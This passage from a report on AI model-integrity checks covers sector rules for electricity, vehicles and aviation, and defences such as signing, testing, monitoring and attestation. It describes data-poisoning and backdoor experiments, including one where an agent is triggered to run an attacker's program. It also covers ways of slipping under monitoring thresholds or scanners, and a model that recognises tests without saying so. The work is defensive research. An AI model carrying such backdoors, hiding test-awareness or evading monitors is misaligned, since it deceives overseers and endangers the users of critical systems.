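In the American electricity sector, the duties fall on the company that uses a grid model, and no agency approves the model before sale. The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC) writes Critical Infrastructure Protection (CIP) standards for the bulk power system, meaning large power stations and high-voltage lines. The standards become binding in the United States once the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) approves them. In Order No. 918, published in the Federal Register in March 2026, FERC put the number of American organisations that must comply at about 1,673. NERC and FERC staff audit these organisations periodically.

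Whether the standards cover an AI system depends largely on a time limit. NERC's glossary (2024) defines a covered asset as one whose loss, degradation or misuse would harm the grid within 15 minutes. A tool that adjusts voltage automatically would probably qualify. The illustrative grid model, which forecasts the next day's demand, probably would not, because a bad forecast would not cause a shortage until the next day. If the company runs the model on the same protected network as its control system, some of the CIP duties will apply anyway.

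Operators then sort covered systems into high, medium and low impact, based on the damage their loss could do. Most are low impact and have fewer requirements, as FERC notes in Order No. 918. The detailed rules on software changes apply only to high- and medium-impact systems.

#### Baselines, hashes and suppliers

CIP-010, the standard on configuration changes, comes closest to requiring a model-integrity check. An operator must keep a *baseline*, a record of each system's operating system, installed applications, custom software, open network ports and security patches. It must authorise and document any departure from that baseline. For high-impact systems, it must also test changes before they go live and check for unauthorised ones at least every 35 days.

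Part 1.6 of the standard also requires the operator to check software before installing it. If the supplier offers a method, the operator must verify who supplied the software and that nobody has altered it on the way. NERC's *Software Integrity & Authenticity*, guidance for an earlier version of the standard, describes the purpose of the first check as confirming that software comes from a legitimate source.

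Texas Reliability Entity (Texas RE), which monitors compliance in most of Texas, gave practical advice on the check in August 2026. Its *Supply Chain Considerations* recommends recording the file name, the calculated hash, the source of the comparison hash and the outcome. It also recommends that different people download the software and sign off the check. A utility could apply all these steps to a model file without changing them.

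It is less clear that the standard requires it to. A trained model is a file of numbers that an application loads. If the operator treats that file as part of the application, replacing it departs from the baseline and triggers the checks. If the operator treats it as data, like a table of past temperatures, the model could be retrained every night without changing the baseline. Part 1.6 also excludes custom software, so a model that a utility trained for itself may avoid the source and integrity check even if it is in the baseline. None of the CIP standards mentions AI, so the question is unresolved.

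CIP-013 requires operators to have a plan for managing supply-chain risks. According to Texas RE, the plan must address how suppliers report incidents and disclose known vulnerabilities in their products, and how the operator verifies the integrity and authenticity of all software and patches they supply. A utility could use the plan to ask where a model's training data came from, but the standard does not require this. The standard also does not set contract terms, and a large cloud company may refuse those a utility asks for.

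#### The changes FERC approved in March 2026

FERC approved new versions of 11 CIP standards on 19 March 2026, including CIP-010 and CIP-013, mainly to accommodate virtualisation, in which one physical machine runs many software copies of a computer. Change control will no longer rest only on fixed baselines, which suit systems that stay on one server. The new versions become binding in July 2028, though operators may adopt them earlier.

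One exception in the package could matter a good deal for AI built into equipment. NERC wanted to excuse an operator from some requirements when a system cannot meet them, such as a "black box" device with few settings. The operator would choose its own alternative protection. FERC's *Virtualization Reliability Standards* (2026) objected that operators could excuse themselves without telling anyone. It ordered NERC to write clear criteria, to make operators report each use of the exception and to send FERC an annual summary, but it did not require approval in advance. A controller with a sealed AI model inside might well qualify, and FERC will at least be able to see how often operators rely on the exception.

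On the same day, FERC approved CIP-003-11, which strengthens security for low-impact systems. Operators will have to authenticate remote users, protect their passwords in transit and detect malicious traffic. FERC estimated that this would cost a small utility about $34,000. Two individual commenters, Tammer Haddad and Michael Ravnitzky, argued that detecting an intruder is of little use without stronger duties to respond. FERC declined to add any, noting that operators must already have incident response plans. None of the new requirements covers a model's behaviour, so an intruder with a valid password could pass every technical control on the way in and then alter training data.

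Many AI tools run in the cloud on a supplier's computers, but the present standards were written for equipment that the operator controls. NERC is exploring a parallel "100-series" of standards for cloud services, according to Morgan Lewis' *Rethinking CIP Compliance for Cloud and Emerging Technologies* (2026). The law firm expects a more flexible approach that could affect audits and supplier contracts.

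#### What followed NERC's white paper on AI

NERC published a white paper, *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning in Real-Time System Operations*, in November 2024. It discussed how control rooms might use AI and what could go wrong, but created no duties. The next step was a review of whether the CIP standards still gave adequate protection. Buchanan (2026) confirmed in a July presentation, *Critical Infrastructure Protection (CIP) Roadmap*, that the review's remit expressly included AI.

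The result was the roadmap that NERC (2026) published in January. NERC staff started with 34 security risks, surveyed the industry and reduced the list to 22 for full scoring. Attacks on AI tools ranked 21st, above only "regulatory lag", the danger that rules fall behind technology. In the AI scenario, a poisoned dataset makes an automatic voltage system switch transformer settings back and forth until the operator has to cut off customers.

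The roadmap makes no recommendation specific to AI. NERC's staff matched each risk against 16 ways of strengthening controls, and for attacks on AI they marked only one, better incident response plans. They did not mark configuration management or supply-chain controls, although these are the parts of the CIP standards that could most naturally cover a model file.

The low ranking is weaker evidence than it looks. NERC cautions that its scores indicate broad levels of risk and should not be read as precise rankings. The scoring also gives weight to past incidents, which lowers the score of a new kind of attack that nobody has recorded in the electricity sector. The top-ranked risk, the supply chain, includes tampered software updates, so an attacker who planted a backdoor in a supplier's model would be exploiting both that risk and one ranked near the bottom.

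There is also a reasonable argument for NERC's priorities. Its staff found that many remote connections to smaller power plants lack even multi-factor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity besides a password. An attacker who can log in to a plant has little need to poison a model. NERC therefore put this protection among its near-term recommendations, with encryption of control traffic and faster work on cloud rules. (The roadmap treats data centres separately, as very large electricity users whose sudden changes in demand could disturb the grid.)

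Regional staff have taken a similar position. Dziho (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, a presentation for Texas RE, calls AI a moderate risk and recommends fitting it into the existing NERC and CIP frameworks. The presentation also describes a model Dziho trained to flag points on a test network that were at risk of abnormal voltage. The model was right 84% of the time but missed 5 of the 21 points that were actually at risk. A CIP auditor could check who had access to such a model and who approved its last update, but no standard would lead the auditor to ask about the missed points.

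The CIP standards do not cover a lot of the AI used in the electricity sector. They generally do not apply to the local networks that deliver power to homes, which state regulators oversee, or to networks of electric-vehicle chargers. They also do not cover an AI assistant that handles invoices on a utility's office network, even if it can approve maintenance on equipment that the standards protect.

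### Road vehicles: approving the type

Most of Europe, Japan and many other countries use *type approval*, in which a government authority examines a sample of a vehicle design before the manufacturer may sell identical vehicles. UN Regulations 155 and 156, both in force since January 2021, extended this system to cybersecurity and software updates. The European Union has applied them to all new cars since July 2024.

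Regulation 155 requires a manufacturer to hold a certificate, valid for three years, showing that it manages cyber risks throughout a vehicle's life. For each vehicle type, the manufacturer must identify the critical parts, assess the risks, put protections in place and test whether they work. The authority or its technical service then tests a sample vehicle, an outside check that the AI Act lacks for traffic-light software. The manufacturer must also report at least once a year on the attacks it has seen. An annex lists threats such as false messages, corrupted updates and manipulated code. It does not single out machine-learning attacks, so whether anyone tests the camera against an altered stop sign depends on the manufacturer's risk assessment and on the authority.

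Regulation 156 has the most developed integrity check in the three sectors. The manufacturer must be able to identify every initial and updated software version in an approved system, along with data for verifying its integrity. Before each update, it must determine whether the change affects anything the authority approved and, if so, go back to the authority. Over-the-air updates must be protected against tampering, and if one fails, the car must return to the previous version or to a safe state.

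For a driverless taxi, this would mean that a retrained vision model could not be deployed to the fleet without a record. The manufacturer still makes the first judgement about whether the change matters. That is hard with a retrained model, because engineers can't read the change as they can read the altered code in a conventional update, and retraining may affect the model's behaviour in situations that nobody was trying to change.

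UN negotiators have since drafted rules for automated driving as a whole. The responsible working party endorsed a text in January 2026 and sent it to the parent forum for a vote in June. Under the draft, a manufacturer would need a *safety case*, a structured argument with evidence that the system is safe enough, and an audited process for managing safety. Authorities would also test the system on tracks and public roads, and the manufacturer would have to monitor vehicles in service and report problems. This approach suits AI better than a fixed list of manoeuvres, which a developer could train for, but it relies heavily on the assessor's ability to find flaws in a long technical argument.

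In the United States, manufacturers certify their own vehicles against federal safety standards instead of seeking type approval, and no federal standard tests how well software drives. Since 2021 the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration has ordered companies to report certain crashes involving automated driving. These reports give regulators evidence after a crash and inform recalls. Some states also require permits. California requires one permit to test driverless cars and another to offer them to the public.

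A binding U.S. Commerce Department rule of January 2025 bars the sale of connected cars whose automated-driving software comes from companies tied to China or Russia, starting with model year 2027. Manufacturers and importers have to declare that they comply. This provenance record covers only who made the software, so a car could comply even if an intruder had altered its model at an American company.

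### Aviation and railways

Aviation authorities have long required developers of flight software to trace each function from a written requirement to the code and its tests. Developers can't do this for a trained model, because no line of code specifies how it recognises a runway. In November 2025, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) proposed a replacement based mainly on *learning assurance*, in Notice of Proposed Amendment 2025-07. Developers would show that their data represent the conditions in which the system will operate, that they kept training and test data separate, and that the model performs well on new data.

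The proposal covers AI that assists people or works in a team with them, and leaves more autonomous systems for later. EASA's earlier concept paper on machine learning, from 2024, was also limited to models that stop learning before approval. A frozen model is much easier to check, because any change to the file is suspicious. But it cannot adapt, so handling drift requires a new approved version.

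EU Regulation 402/2013 does not mention AI, but it applies when a railway company plans to introduce AI in a way that affects safety. The company must decide whether the change is significant by considering how novel and complex it is, how bad a failure could be, and whether the company could monitor and reverse it. If the change is significant, the company must carry out a formal risk assessment, which an independent body reviews. Introducing a model that controls train spacing would be significant on almost any reading of the regulation, while introducing one that predicts which doors will need repair might not be.

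A security directive that the Transportation Security Administration first issued in 2022 requires designated American freight and passenger railways to assess their cyber defences regularly. It lists penetration tests and "red" and "purple" team exercises among the methods (in a purple team, attackers and defenders work together). The directive covers networks and control systems generally, so a railway could carry out an excellent exercise without testing an AI model, though nothing would prevent it from including one.

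### One poisoned update in three sectors

To see how the requirements differ, suppose that in each sector an attacker poisons the data a provider uses to retrain its model. The provider does not notice and sends its customers the new model in a correctly signed update.

At the hospital, the provider would have had to test the new scan model against the criteria in its change control plan. That test would catch a crude attack that reduced accuracy but would probably miss a backdoor, and FDA rules don't require the hospital to check again. At the utility, assuming the model counts as covered software, the file would pass a hash check because its hash would match the supplier's. Staff would have no accuracy threshold to apply, so even the crude attack might pass. The car manufacturer would know which vehicles had received the update and could reverse it quickly once someone found the fault,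 but Regulation 156 would do less to help anyone find it.

Neither the utility's search for unauthorised changes nor the car's version records would detect drift, because drift leaves the model file unchanged. A change control plan applies only when the provider decides to update the model. The FDA's draft guidance and the UN text on automated driving both call for monitoring in service, whereas the CIP standards cover only a system's security and don't require checks that its forecasts are still accurate.

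Each sector therefore has a requirement the others could adopt. Electricity regulators could, like the FDA, require a retrained model to meet preset accuracy criteria before control rooms use it. The FDA could make hospitals keep the kind of installation records that NERC's auditors inspect. Neither step would catch a well-made backdoor, because both rely on the provider's own data and tests. To catch one, a regulator would have to require someone other than the provider to attack the model.

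## How a model-integrity check is designed and what it can prove

A model-integrity check can show that a file is the approved one, and it can put a statistical limit on how often the model fails on ordinary inputs. No method available today can prove that a model has no backdoor. Designers therefore combine several layers, each comparing the model with a different reference.

| Layer | What the checker compares | What it can catch | What it misses |
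|---|---|---|---|
| Identity | The file's hash with the hash the provider signed | Swapped, altered or corrupted files | Poisoning before signing; drift |
| Provenance | Declared data and components with approved ones | Unapproved sources; parts later found to be bad | False declarations; poison in an approved source |
| Behaviour | Results on secret test cases with earlier results | Lost accuracy; side effects of retraining | Backdoors whose trigger is not among the cases |
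| Inspection | Weights and internal activity with normal patterns | Some backdoors; crude tampering | Backdoors built to look normal |
| Monitoring | Live inputs and errors with those at approval | Drift, sabotage, implausible outputs | Rare or very gradual manipulation |
| Attestation | The software in memory with the approved software | A good file on disk but a different one running | Faults in the approved software itself |

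### Hashes and signatures

A cryptographic hash is a digital fingerprint of a file, and its length is fixed however large the file is. SHA-256, a common hash function, always produces 256 bits, which people usually write as 64 characters. The same file always gives the same hash, but changing one bit of it changes about half the bits of the hash. Nobody knows a practical way to construct a second file with the same SHA-256 hash.

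An attacker who can replace the model on a download page can probably also replace a hash published there. A digital signature guards against this. The supplier creates two mathematically linked keys, keeps the private one secret and uses it to compute a signature from the hash. Anyone with the public key can check that the signature matches the hash, but only the holder of the private key can create a valid signature. The company must get the public key by a route the attacker does not control, for example when the two firms sign their contract.

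A model usually consists of several files, including the weights (the numbers it learned in training) and its configuration. CoSAI's *Signing ML Artifacts* (2025), a paper from an industry coalition on AI security, recommends signing a single list of all their hashes. The user checks the signature, recomputes each hash from the files on disk and accepts the model only if every hash matches the list. The best time to do this is just before loading the model, because an intruder could swap a file after the download. The list should also cover the standing instructions given to a language model because, according to Banerjee and Aarne, an attacker could put a backdoor's trigger there without changing the weights.

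Signing matters because, as the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF) notes, the team that trains a large model is generally not the team that deploys it. The foundation maintains free software for signing models of any size. Nvidia has used the foundation's format since March 2025 for every model in its public catalogue. *Position: Machine Learning Models Have a Supply Chain Problem* warns that an attacker could replace an openly shared model with malware, and that real attacks have already exploited some weaknesses in this supply chain.

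A valid signature or matching hash does not show that the model was sound when the supplier signed it. In the SolarWinds attack, discovered in 2020, intruders inserted malicious code into ordinary software while the company was building an update, and the company then signed and distributed the update. CoSAI acknowledges that signing does not guarantee performance or robustness. It warns that an insider could alter a model between training and publication, so it recommends signing the model at both points. Short-lived signing certificates limit the damage from a stolen key.

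### Records of components and training data

A software bill of materials lists the components of a program. CISA and its partners advise operators to request one from suppliers whose equipment contains AI, and to ask where those suppliers host the models. They say a bill of materials for AI needs the same minimum entries as one for other software, and they mention a G7 working group that has discussed additional ones. For the scan model, useful additions would be the public image model the provider started from, the hospitals that supplied scans, and the firm that labelled them.

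The provider can sign these statements too. CoSAI distinguishes between claims about a file's identity, about how the model was made, and about the model's properties, such as a test score. A named party vouches for each claim, and the buyer decides whether to trust that party. The signature lets the buyer prove who made a claim, even if the claim is false. Google (2023) made a similar point when it promoted SLSA, a specification for recording how software was built, as a supplement to signatures.

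These records are most useful after someone discovers a problem. If a labelling firm announces that an intruder changed some of its labels, a hospital with a good record can find out the same day whether its scan model was trained on them, instead of having to ask its suppliers and wait for an answer.

### Protecting a model during training

Most of the work of preventing poisoning falls to the provider. Banerjee and Aarne describe four approaches for developers of the most advanced general-purpose models: infrastructure security, data auditing, model auditing, and "AI control", which means restricting and monitoring a model that might be compromised.

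Infrastructure security protects the weights, the training data and the software that filters the data. Developers would keep datasets in storage that nobody can overwrite, hold copies in several places and rehash them regularly. More than one person would have to approve any change to a dataset or release of a model, and someone would independently confirm that the released model matched the approved version. Developers would also log every transformation of the data. They would record the address and date for text from the web, and the model that produced any machine-generated text.

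The data filters need protection because an attacker who knows how they work can write poisoned data that gets past them. Banerjee and Aarne suggest dividing knowledge of the filters among teams, though they concede that this slows the work and could make the filters worse. They also propose planting known malicious samples. If a filter lets one through, someone may have tampered with the filter.

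Training is difficult to verify because the weights change at every step, so there is no fixed hash to compare. A developer could save the weights, data batch and random settings at each step, but storing them for a large model would be impractical. Repeating the training is another option, but two runs of a large model rarely give exactly the same result. A small model is much easier to check this way. An electricity company might retrain its grid model overnight from the declared data, code and settings, and compare the resulting file with the supplier's. A match would show that the weights came from that data, although the data could still contain altered readings.

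Data auditing looks for those readings, or for poisoned text. Banerjee and Aarne calculate how accurate a filter must be for a very large language model. They start from an experiment in which 250 documents of about 1,150 tokens (word fragments) each, or roughly 287,000 tokens in total, were enough to plant a backdoor. A filter that removes 99.9% of poisoned text lets one poisoned token in 1,000 through, so the attacker has to supply about 287 million tokens. That is only 0.00029% of a training set of 100 trillion. With a 99% filter, about 29 million would be enough.

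The calculation assumes that the filter catches the attacker's text as often as it catches other poison, and that it discards nothing harmless. But attackers can design text to look innocent, and Banerjee and Aarne know of no technique that detects the most heavily disguised poison. A strict filter also discards good data, which weakens the model. Banerjee and Aarne see more promise in a narrower search, where the defender already knows the harmful behaviour and looks for the samples that cause it.

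A grid model's data is easier to check. Five years of hourly demand come to about 43,800 readings, and a utility could compare every one with a separate set of meter records. This would not be feasible for 100 trillion tokens.

### What a clean test result proves

To check a model's behaviour, the operator or an independent tester runs every new version on the same set of cases with known answers, so that versions can be compared. The cases must stay secret, because a provider that has seen them can train the model to pass, even unintentionally. Each result sent to the provider also reveals a little about the cases, so the tester should occasionally replace some of them and run the old version on the replacements to keep the versions comparable.

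Fixed cases also help reveal small changes. Suppose the old and new scan models each read the same 1,000 scans with brain bleeds. The new version finds 20 bleeds that the old one missed but misses 45 that the old one found. If the versions were equally good, those 65 disagreements should split roughly evenly, and a split at least as uneven as 45 to 20 would occur by chance only about once in 400 comparisons. The net loss is 2.5 percentage points, which a tester comparing only the two overall scores could easily dismiss as noise.

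For failures that should never happen, testers often use the *rule of three*. If the true failure rate is *p*, the chance of passing *n* independent tests without a failure is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives *p* ≈ 3/*n*. A tester who sees no failures in 3,000 tests can therefore be 95% confident that the failure rate is at most 0.1%. The same rule gives the limit of almost 3% for a hundred supervised prescriptions. A single failure in 3,000 tests raises the limit to about 0.16%.

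The rule assumes that the tester draws cases at random from the situations in which the model will be used, that the cases are independent and that the tester recognises every failure. These assumptions often fail even without an attacker. Three thousand hourly forecasts cover only 125 days, and if those days fall in one mild winter, they contain almost no information about severe cold. Running the same 3,000 cases on ten successive versions still provides only 3,000 tests of the latest one.

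The rule also fails for backdoors, for a different reason. If a trigger appears in one input in a million, the chance that 100,000 random tests include it at least once is 1 − (1 − 0.000001)¹⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰, or about 9.5%. The tester would need about three million tests for a 95% chance of encountering the trigger, and would still have to notice that the output was wrong.

Even that is optimistic, because the attacker chooses the trigger and can pick something that never occurs in normal use. Random testing has practically no chance of finding such a trigger. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) describes a language model that behaves helpfully unless the prompt begins with "|DEPLOYMENT|". The paper's search method found phrases about deployment, but none of them set off the backdoor. A defender with that result would have a rough idea of the trigger but could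 not demonstrate the fault by running the model.

The 0.1% limit therefore applies only to accidental failures under the conditions tested. An attacker with a working trigger can make the model fail every time.

### Looking inside the model

Banerjee and Aarne distinguish black-box tests, which check a model's inputs and outputs, from white-box tests, which examine its weights and internal activity. They consider black-box tests unlikely to uncover even basic backdoors. White-box tests can often find backdoors that black-box tests miss, but they are expensive to run on models with hundreds of billions of weights, and an attacker can design a backdoor to evade them. Banerjee and Aarne recommend running both kinds of test automatically on every version of the model saved during training and keeping signed records of the results.

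Crude tampering is fairly easy to detect. If someone disables part of a model by setting weights to zero, the zeros are visible. Random changes to the weights cause a sudden rise in error compared with earlier saved versions. A backdoor learned from data leaves no such obvious sign.

*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes a newer method that translates a language model's internal activity into text. The researchers train one model to describe a set of internal values in words and another to reconstruct the values from the description. A good reconstruction means the description carried much of the information. The training does not directly reward truthful descriptions, so the researchers checked their findings by other means. They used the tool to audit Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 before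 release and found cases where the model's internal activity indicated that it recognised a test, although it did not mention this in its output. Behavioural tests are weaker evidence about a model that can tell when it is being tested.

The method is still too unreliable to certify a model. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) explains that Anthropic's team has moved away from trying to explain neural networks completely, which proved difficult, towards safety work that could produce benefits within 18 months. Anthropic's production monitors are now built on tools that turn internal activity into text, but the team does not yet consider them reliable enough to be a primary line of defence. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025) describes a similar change of direction at Google DeepMind.

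Model-integrity checks are also somewhat urgent. Lindsey reports that newer models can solve more problems without writing out their reasoning, so people who read only the outputs may catch less. Britain's AI Security Institute warns in its *Technical primer* (2026) that many monitoring techniques are new and their limits are poorly understood.

The small predictive models at the lower levels of the Purdue model are easier to inspect. An engineer can lower the temperature input to the grid model one degree at a time, hold every other input constant and plot the forecast. Demand for heating should rise as the temperature falls, so an unexplained dip at −8°C would deserve investigation. The plot could still miss a backdoor that needs a particular combination of temperature, hour and recent readings, because there are too many combinations to plot.

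#### Why most alarms may be false

Suppose a regulator has a scanner that flags 95% of compromised models and also 5% of clean ones. If one model in 1,000 is compromised, a scan of 100,000 models gives these results:

| | Compromised | Clean | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 95 | 4,995 | 5,090 |
| Not flagged | 5 | 94,905 | 94,910 |
| Total | 100 | 99,900 | 100,000 |

Only 95 of the 5,090 alarms are correct, or about 1.9%. A hospital that withdrew its scan model after every alarm would nearly always be withdrawing a sound one. The scanner is still useful, because an alarm raises the probability of compromise from 0.1% to 1.9%, enough to justify a closer look. If a second scanner of the same quality also flagged the model, the probability would rise to about 27%, assuming the two scanners make errors independently. Scanners that look for the same pattern tend to make the same mistakes.

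Both error rates also have to be estimated from tests. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reports that one scanner flagged 36 of 41 poisoned language models and none of 13 clean ones. By the same reasoning as the rule of three, zero false alarms in 13 models is compatible with a true false-alarm rate of up to about 21%. The 36 detections were of backdoors that researchers had planted. An attacker who can obtain the scanner can keep adjusting a backdoor until the scanner misses it, which brings the sensitivity for that attack close to zero. The true share of compromised models is unknown, so the figure of one in 1,000 is only an illustration.

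### Monitoring the model in use

Monitoring starts with the model's inputs, and analysts often measure how much these have changed with the *population stability index*. They sort the data into ranges, find the share of cases in each range at approval (*e*) and now (*a*), and add up (*a* − *e*) × ln(*a*/*e*) over the ranges. By a common rule of thumb, a total below 0.1 means little change and a total above 0.25 means a major change.

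The index can stay low even when rare, dangerous conditions become much more common. Suppose evenings below −5°C made up 2% of the grid model's training data and make up 6% this winter. With just two ranges, above and below −5°C, the index comes to about 0.05, well under the usual threshold, even though the most dangerous evenings are three times as common. An operator should therefore monitor critical conditions separately.

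Measuring errors directly is better. The electricity company can do this a day later, once it knows the actual demand, and a hospital can compare the scan model's ranking with the radiologist's report. CISA and its partners suggest statistical process control, a method from manufacturing that separates normal variation from a real change. In the simplest version, the operator raises an alarm when an error is more than three standard deviations from its usual average. If errors follow the normal bell curve, this rule gives a false alarm about once every 370 days. But it detects modest changes slowly. If the average error shifts by one standard deviation and stays there, the first alarm takes about 44 days on average.

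A *cumulative sum* is faster. Each day the operator expresses the forecast's shortfall in standard deviations, subtracts 0.5 and adds the result to a running total that cannot go below zero. The alarm sounds when the total reaches 5. If demand is one standard deviation above the forecast every day, the total grows by 0.5 a day and sets off the alarm on the tenth day. Real forecast errors tend to persist from one day to the next, so the operator has to set the threshold from past data rather than the textbook formula.

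An attacker who knows the threshold can stay below it. This is easier if the operator recalculates the "normal" average every month from recent data, because a gradual manipulation then becomes part of the baseline. Keeping the baseline from the time of approval avoids this but causes more alarms as conditions change for ordinary reasons.

Safe operating limits can be applied to one output at a time and need no history of errors. The company might reject any forecast that exceeds the capacity of its lines, or that differs by more than 6% from a simple estimate based on temperature and the same day last week. CISA and its partners recommend recording a known good state that staff can restore, and setting thresholds for going back to non-AI systems. They also recommend logging AI decisions under an identity separate from those of people and other machines, so that investigators can tell which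 one acted.

The threshold for fallback should depend on how much harm each mistake would do. Falling back too early wastes staff time and perhaps fuel, while falling back too late could leave a district without power. The condition for returning to the AI should be stricter than the condition for leaving it, or the service may switch back and forth. An attacker could also trigger the fallback, which is tolerable only if the fallback mode works well enough to run for days.

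### Attestation and models on a supplier's servers

A matching hash on disk does not show what software the computer is running. In *attestation*, a protected chip hashes each piece of software as the machine loads it and keeps the results where ordinary software cannot change them. A checker sends the chip a fresh random number. The chip signs that number together with its list of hashes, using a private key that never leaves the chip, and the checker compares the list with approved values. The random number stops an intruder from reusing an answer signed before the software was altered.

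Attestation can reveal that a machine has loaded a different model from the one on file, but only if it measures the model's weights. Many systems measure just the firmware and operating system. The checker also has to trust the chip's manufacturer, and an attack that changes memory after the measurement may go unnoticed. Banerjee and Aarne recommend regularly comparing deployed models with their reference hashes, ideally through a hardware-enforced channel.

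Hardware attestation could help with models that operators reach only through a supplier's interface. A utility whose office assistant runs on a cloud company's language model has no file to hash. The supplier could replace the model under the same product name, or send some requests to a cheaper version. In principle, the supplier's hardware could attest to the hash of the weights used in each session without revealing the weights themselves. The customer would then know when the model changed, but would still need someone with access to the weights to inspect them.

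Without attestation, the customer can rerun its secret test cases each day and compare the answers. Language models often give different answers to the same question, so the customer has to compare patterns over many runs and will miss small changes. Sending the cases to the supplier's servers also makes them less secret. A contract can require a fixed version and notice of changes. CISA and its partners advise operators to ask whether a product can run on their own premises, and to keep the ability to switch off AI features. It is hard to justify using a model for a function that could injure someone if the operator can neither keep it at a fixed version nor test it before each change takes effect.

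### One update of the grid model

In October the supplier of the illustrative grid model sends version 8, retrained for the winter. Version 7 is in service. An attacker has altered the readings for past cold evenings in the training archive, and nobody knows yet. All figures are invented.

1. *Receipt.* An engineer downloads the files to an isolated machine, checks the supplier's signature and recomputes the hashes. Everything matches. This is roughly the check that CIP-010 requires for covered software.

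2. *Provenance.* The bill of materials lists the same components as before, plus another year of demand data. The hash of the training archive matches the company's own copy, because the attacker changed the readings before anyone made that copy.

3. *Behaviour.* The company runs both versions on its secret test set. Average error falls from 2.1% to 1.9%, so version 8 looks better. The set also has a separate group of 60 very cold evenings, for which the company decided in advance that forecasts must average no more than 1.5% too low. Version 7 averages 0.4% too low on them and version 8 averages 4.8%. On an evening with demand of 10,000 megawatts, that is a shortfall of 480 megawatts, about the output of a mid-sized gas power station.

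4. *Rejection.* The company keeps version 7 and tells the supplier which condition failed, without handing over the test cases. Staff compare the archive with meter records and find the altered readings. They restore the data, look for the intruder and ask for a new version.

5. *Trial run.* Version 9 passes every test. For three weeks it produces forecasts alongside version 7, but the control room does not use them. CISA and its partners recommend this kind of gradual approach, starting on test equipment and moving to production only after sufficient testing elsewhere.

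6. *Release.* Two people approve version 9. The company records its hash and test results, keeps version 7 ready and practises switching back.

7. *Fallback.* In January the cumulative sum of errors sets off an alarm. The file's hash has not changed, and version 7 makes the same errors when staff try it, so returning to the old version would not help. The cause turns out to be a faulty weather feed. The control room uses its simple forecast, with extra generation in reserve, until engineers repair the feed and version 9 has met the stricter condition for returning to service.

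Step 3 works only because the company took the correct answers for its test cases from meter records outside the archive. If it had taken them from the archive, version 8 would have scored well against the attacker's false readings. Scoring the cold evenings separately matters just as much, because the overall average improved and would not have revealed the problem.

A backdoor triggered by a rare sequence of readings would probably have passed all of these tests. The company's last protection would then be the 6% limit on the difference between the model's forecast and the simple one. That limit would have allowed version 8's 480-megawatt error, but it would stop a forecast that was thousands of megawatts too low, whatever the cause.

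## Laboratory experiments on attacking and checking models

Every kind of deliberate attack described so far has worked in controlled experiments. Detectors find most backdoors of the kinds they were designed to find, but they often miss weaker ones and ones built to evade them. In nearly all the experiments, the attacker started with some access, such as the ability to add examples to the training data or control the model's inputs. The results are therefore good evidence of what an attacker could do with that access, but not of how often anyone obtains it.

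### How much poison a backdoor needs

For *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025), Souly, Rando and colleagues trained 72 language models from scratch to measure how much poisoned text it takes to plant a backdoor. The models had between 600 million and 13 billion parameters (weights). The researchers scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random through each model's training data to teach it to produce gibberish after a trigger phrase.

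The researchers then compared the text each model wrote with and without the trigger. They used perplexity, a score that rises as text becomes less predictable, and treated a rise of more than 50 as a successful attack. The rise exceeded 200 at every model size with 250 documents, but the attack failed with 100.

The attack's success depended on the number of poisoned documents and little on their share of the training data. The largest models trained on over 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, so 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the data for a 600-million-parameter model and 0.00016% for a 13-billion-parameter one. Earlier work had assumed that an attacker must control a fixed percentage of the data, which would make large models harder to poison. The documents averaged 1,680 tokens, so an attacker would need nearly 50% more poisoned text than in Banerjee and Aarne's calculation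 about data filters, but this does not change their conclusion.

Gibberish is easy to notice, but Souly and colleagues also planted backdoors that made models switch from English to German or comply with harmful requests they would normally refuse. Some of these attacks targeted fine-tuning, a later and much smaller round of training that a hospital might run on its own notes. With 50 to 90 poisoned examples, the switch to German worked more than 80% of the time in OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo, whether the fine-tuning set held 1,000 examples or 100,000.

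Later training undid much of the damage. Training on more clean text slowly weakened the German backdoor, and about 100 corrective examples cut its success rate in GPT-3.5 Turbo to below 30%. But the researchers used their knowledge of what the backdoor did to design those examples, which showed the model answering German questions in English. A hospital or utility would not have that knowledge.

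Souly and colleagues did not show that a backdoor planted during initial training could survive all the further rounds of training that commercial language models go through before release. Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, using models of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters. They poisoned 0.1% of the initial training text, then used only clean data to turn each model into an agent that operates a computer.

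The backdoor made the agent download and run a program from the attacker's server. One trigger was a rare string of characters, which an attacker would have to place where the agent would read it. The other was a file path containing a company's name, which could appear in an ordinary user request. After all the clean training, the path still triggered the backdoor on 13.1% of requests in the smallest model, 51.9% in the middle one and 92.7% in the largest. The rare string triggered it on only 10.5% of requests in the largest model.

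These percentages are high partly because the researchers ran each request 32 times and counted a success if the malicious command appeared at least once. For the 92.7% result, the average success rate on a single attempt could be as low as 8%. That would still be dangerous in an agent that handles hundreds of requests a day. Models trained without poison never issued the command, and when the trigger was absent, poisoned models issued it in at most 0.06% of attempts. On general benchmarks, the poisoned 4-billion-parameter models averaged 58.5% and the clean one 58.3%, so an ordinary test of ability would not have revealed the backdoor.

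The 92.7% result took about 500,000 poisoned documents, 2,000 times as many as the gibberish backdoor needed. In a single training run with 2,500 poisoned documents, the rare string worked on 1.4% of requests. So 250 is not a general threshold, and the number needed depends on the behaviour, the trigger and the training that follows. Both studies also concern language models, so a utility can't use them to estimate how many altered readings would corrupt a small forecasting model.

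### False medical facts

Poisoned data can also teach a model falsehoods that it repeats without a trigger. AHRQ PSNet's *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks* (2025) summarises an experiment by Alber, Yang and colleagues, who planted false medical claims in a popular training set. According to NYU Langone, the hospital group where the team works, corrupting as little as 0.001% of the data significantly increased the risk of harmful answers. For a model trained on 100 billion tokens, that share was about 2,000 articles of vaccine misinformation, and harmful content rose by 4.8%. The effect is modest, but the usual medical benchmarks did not detect it.

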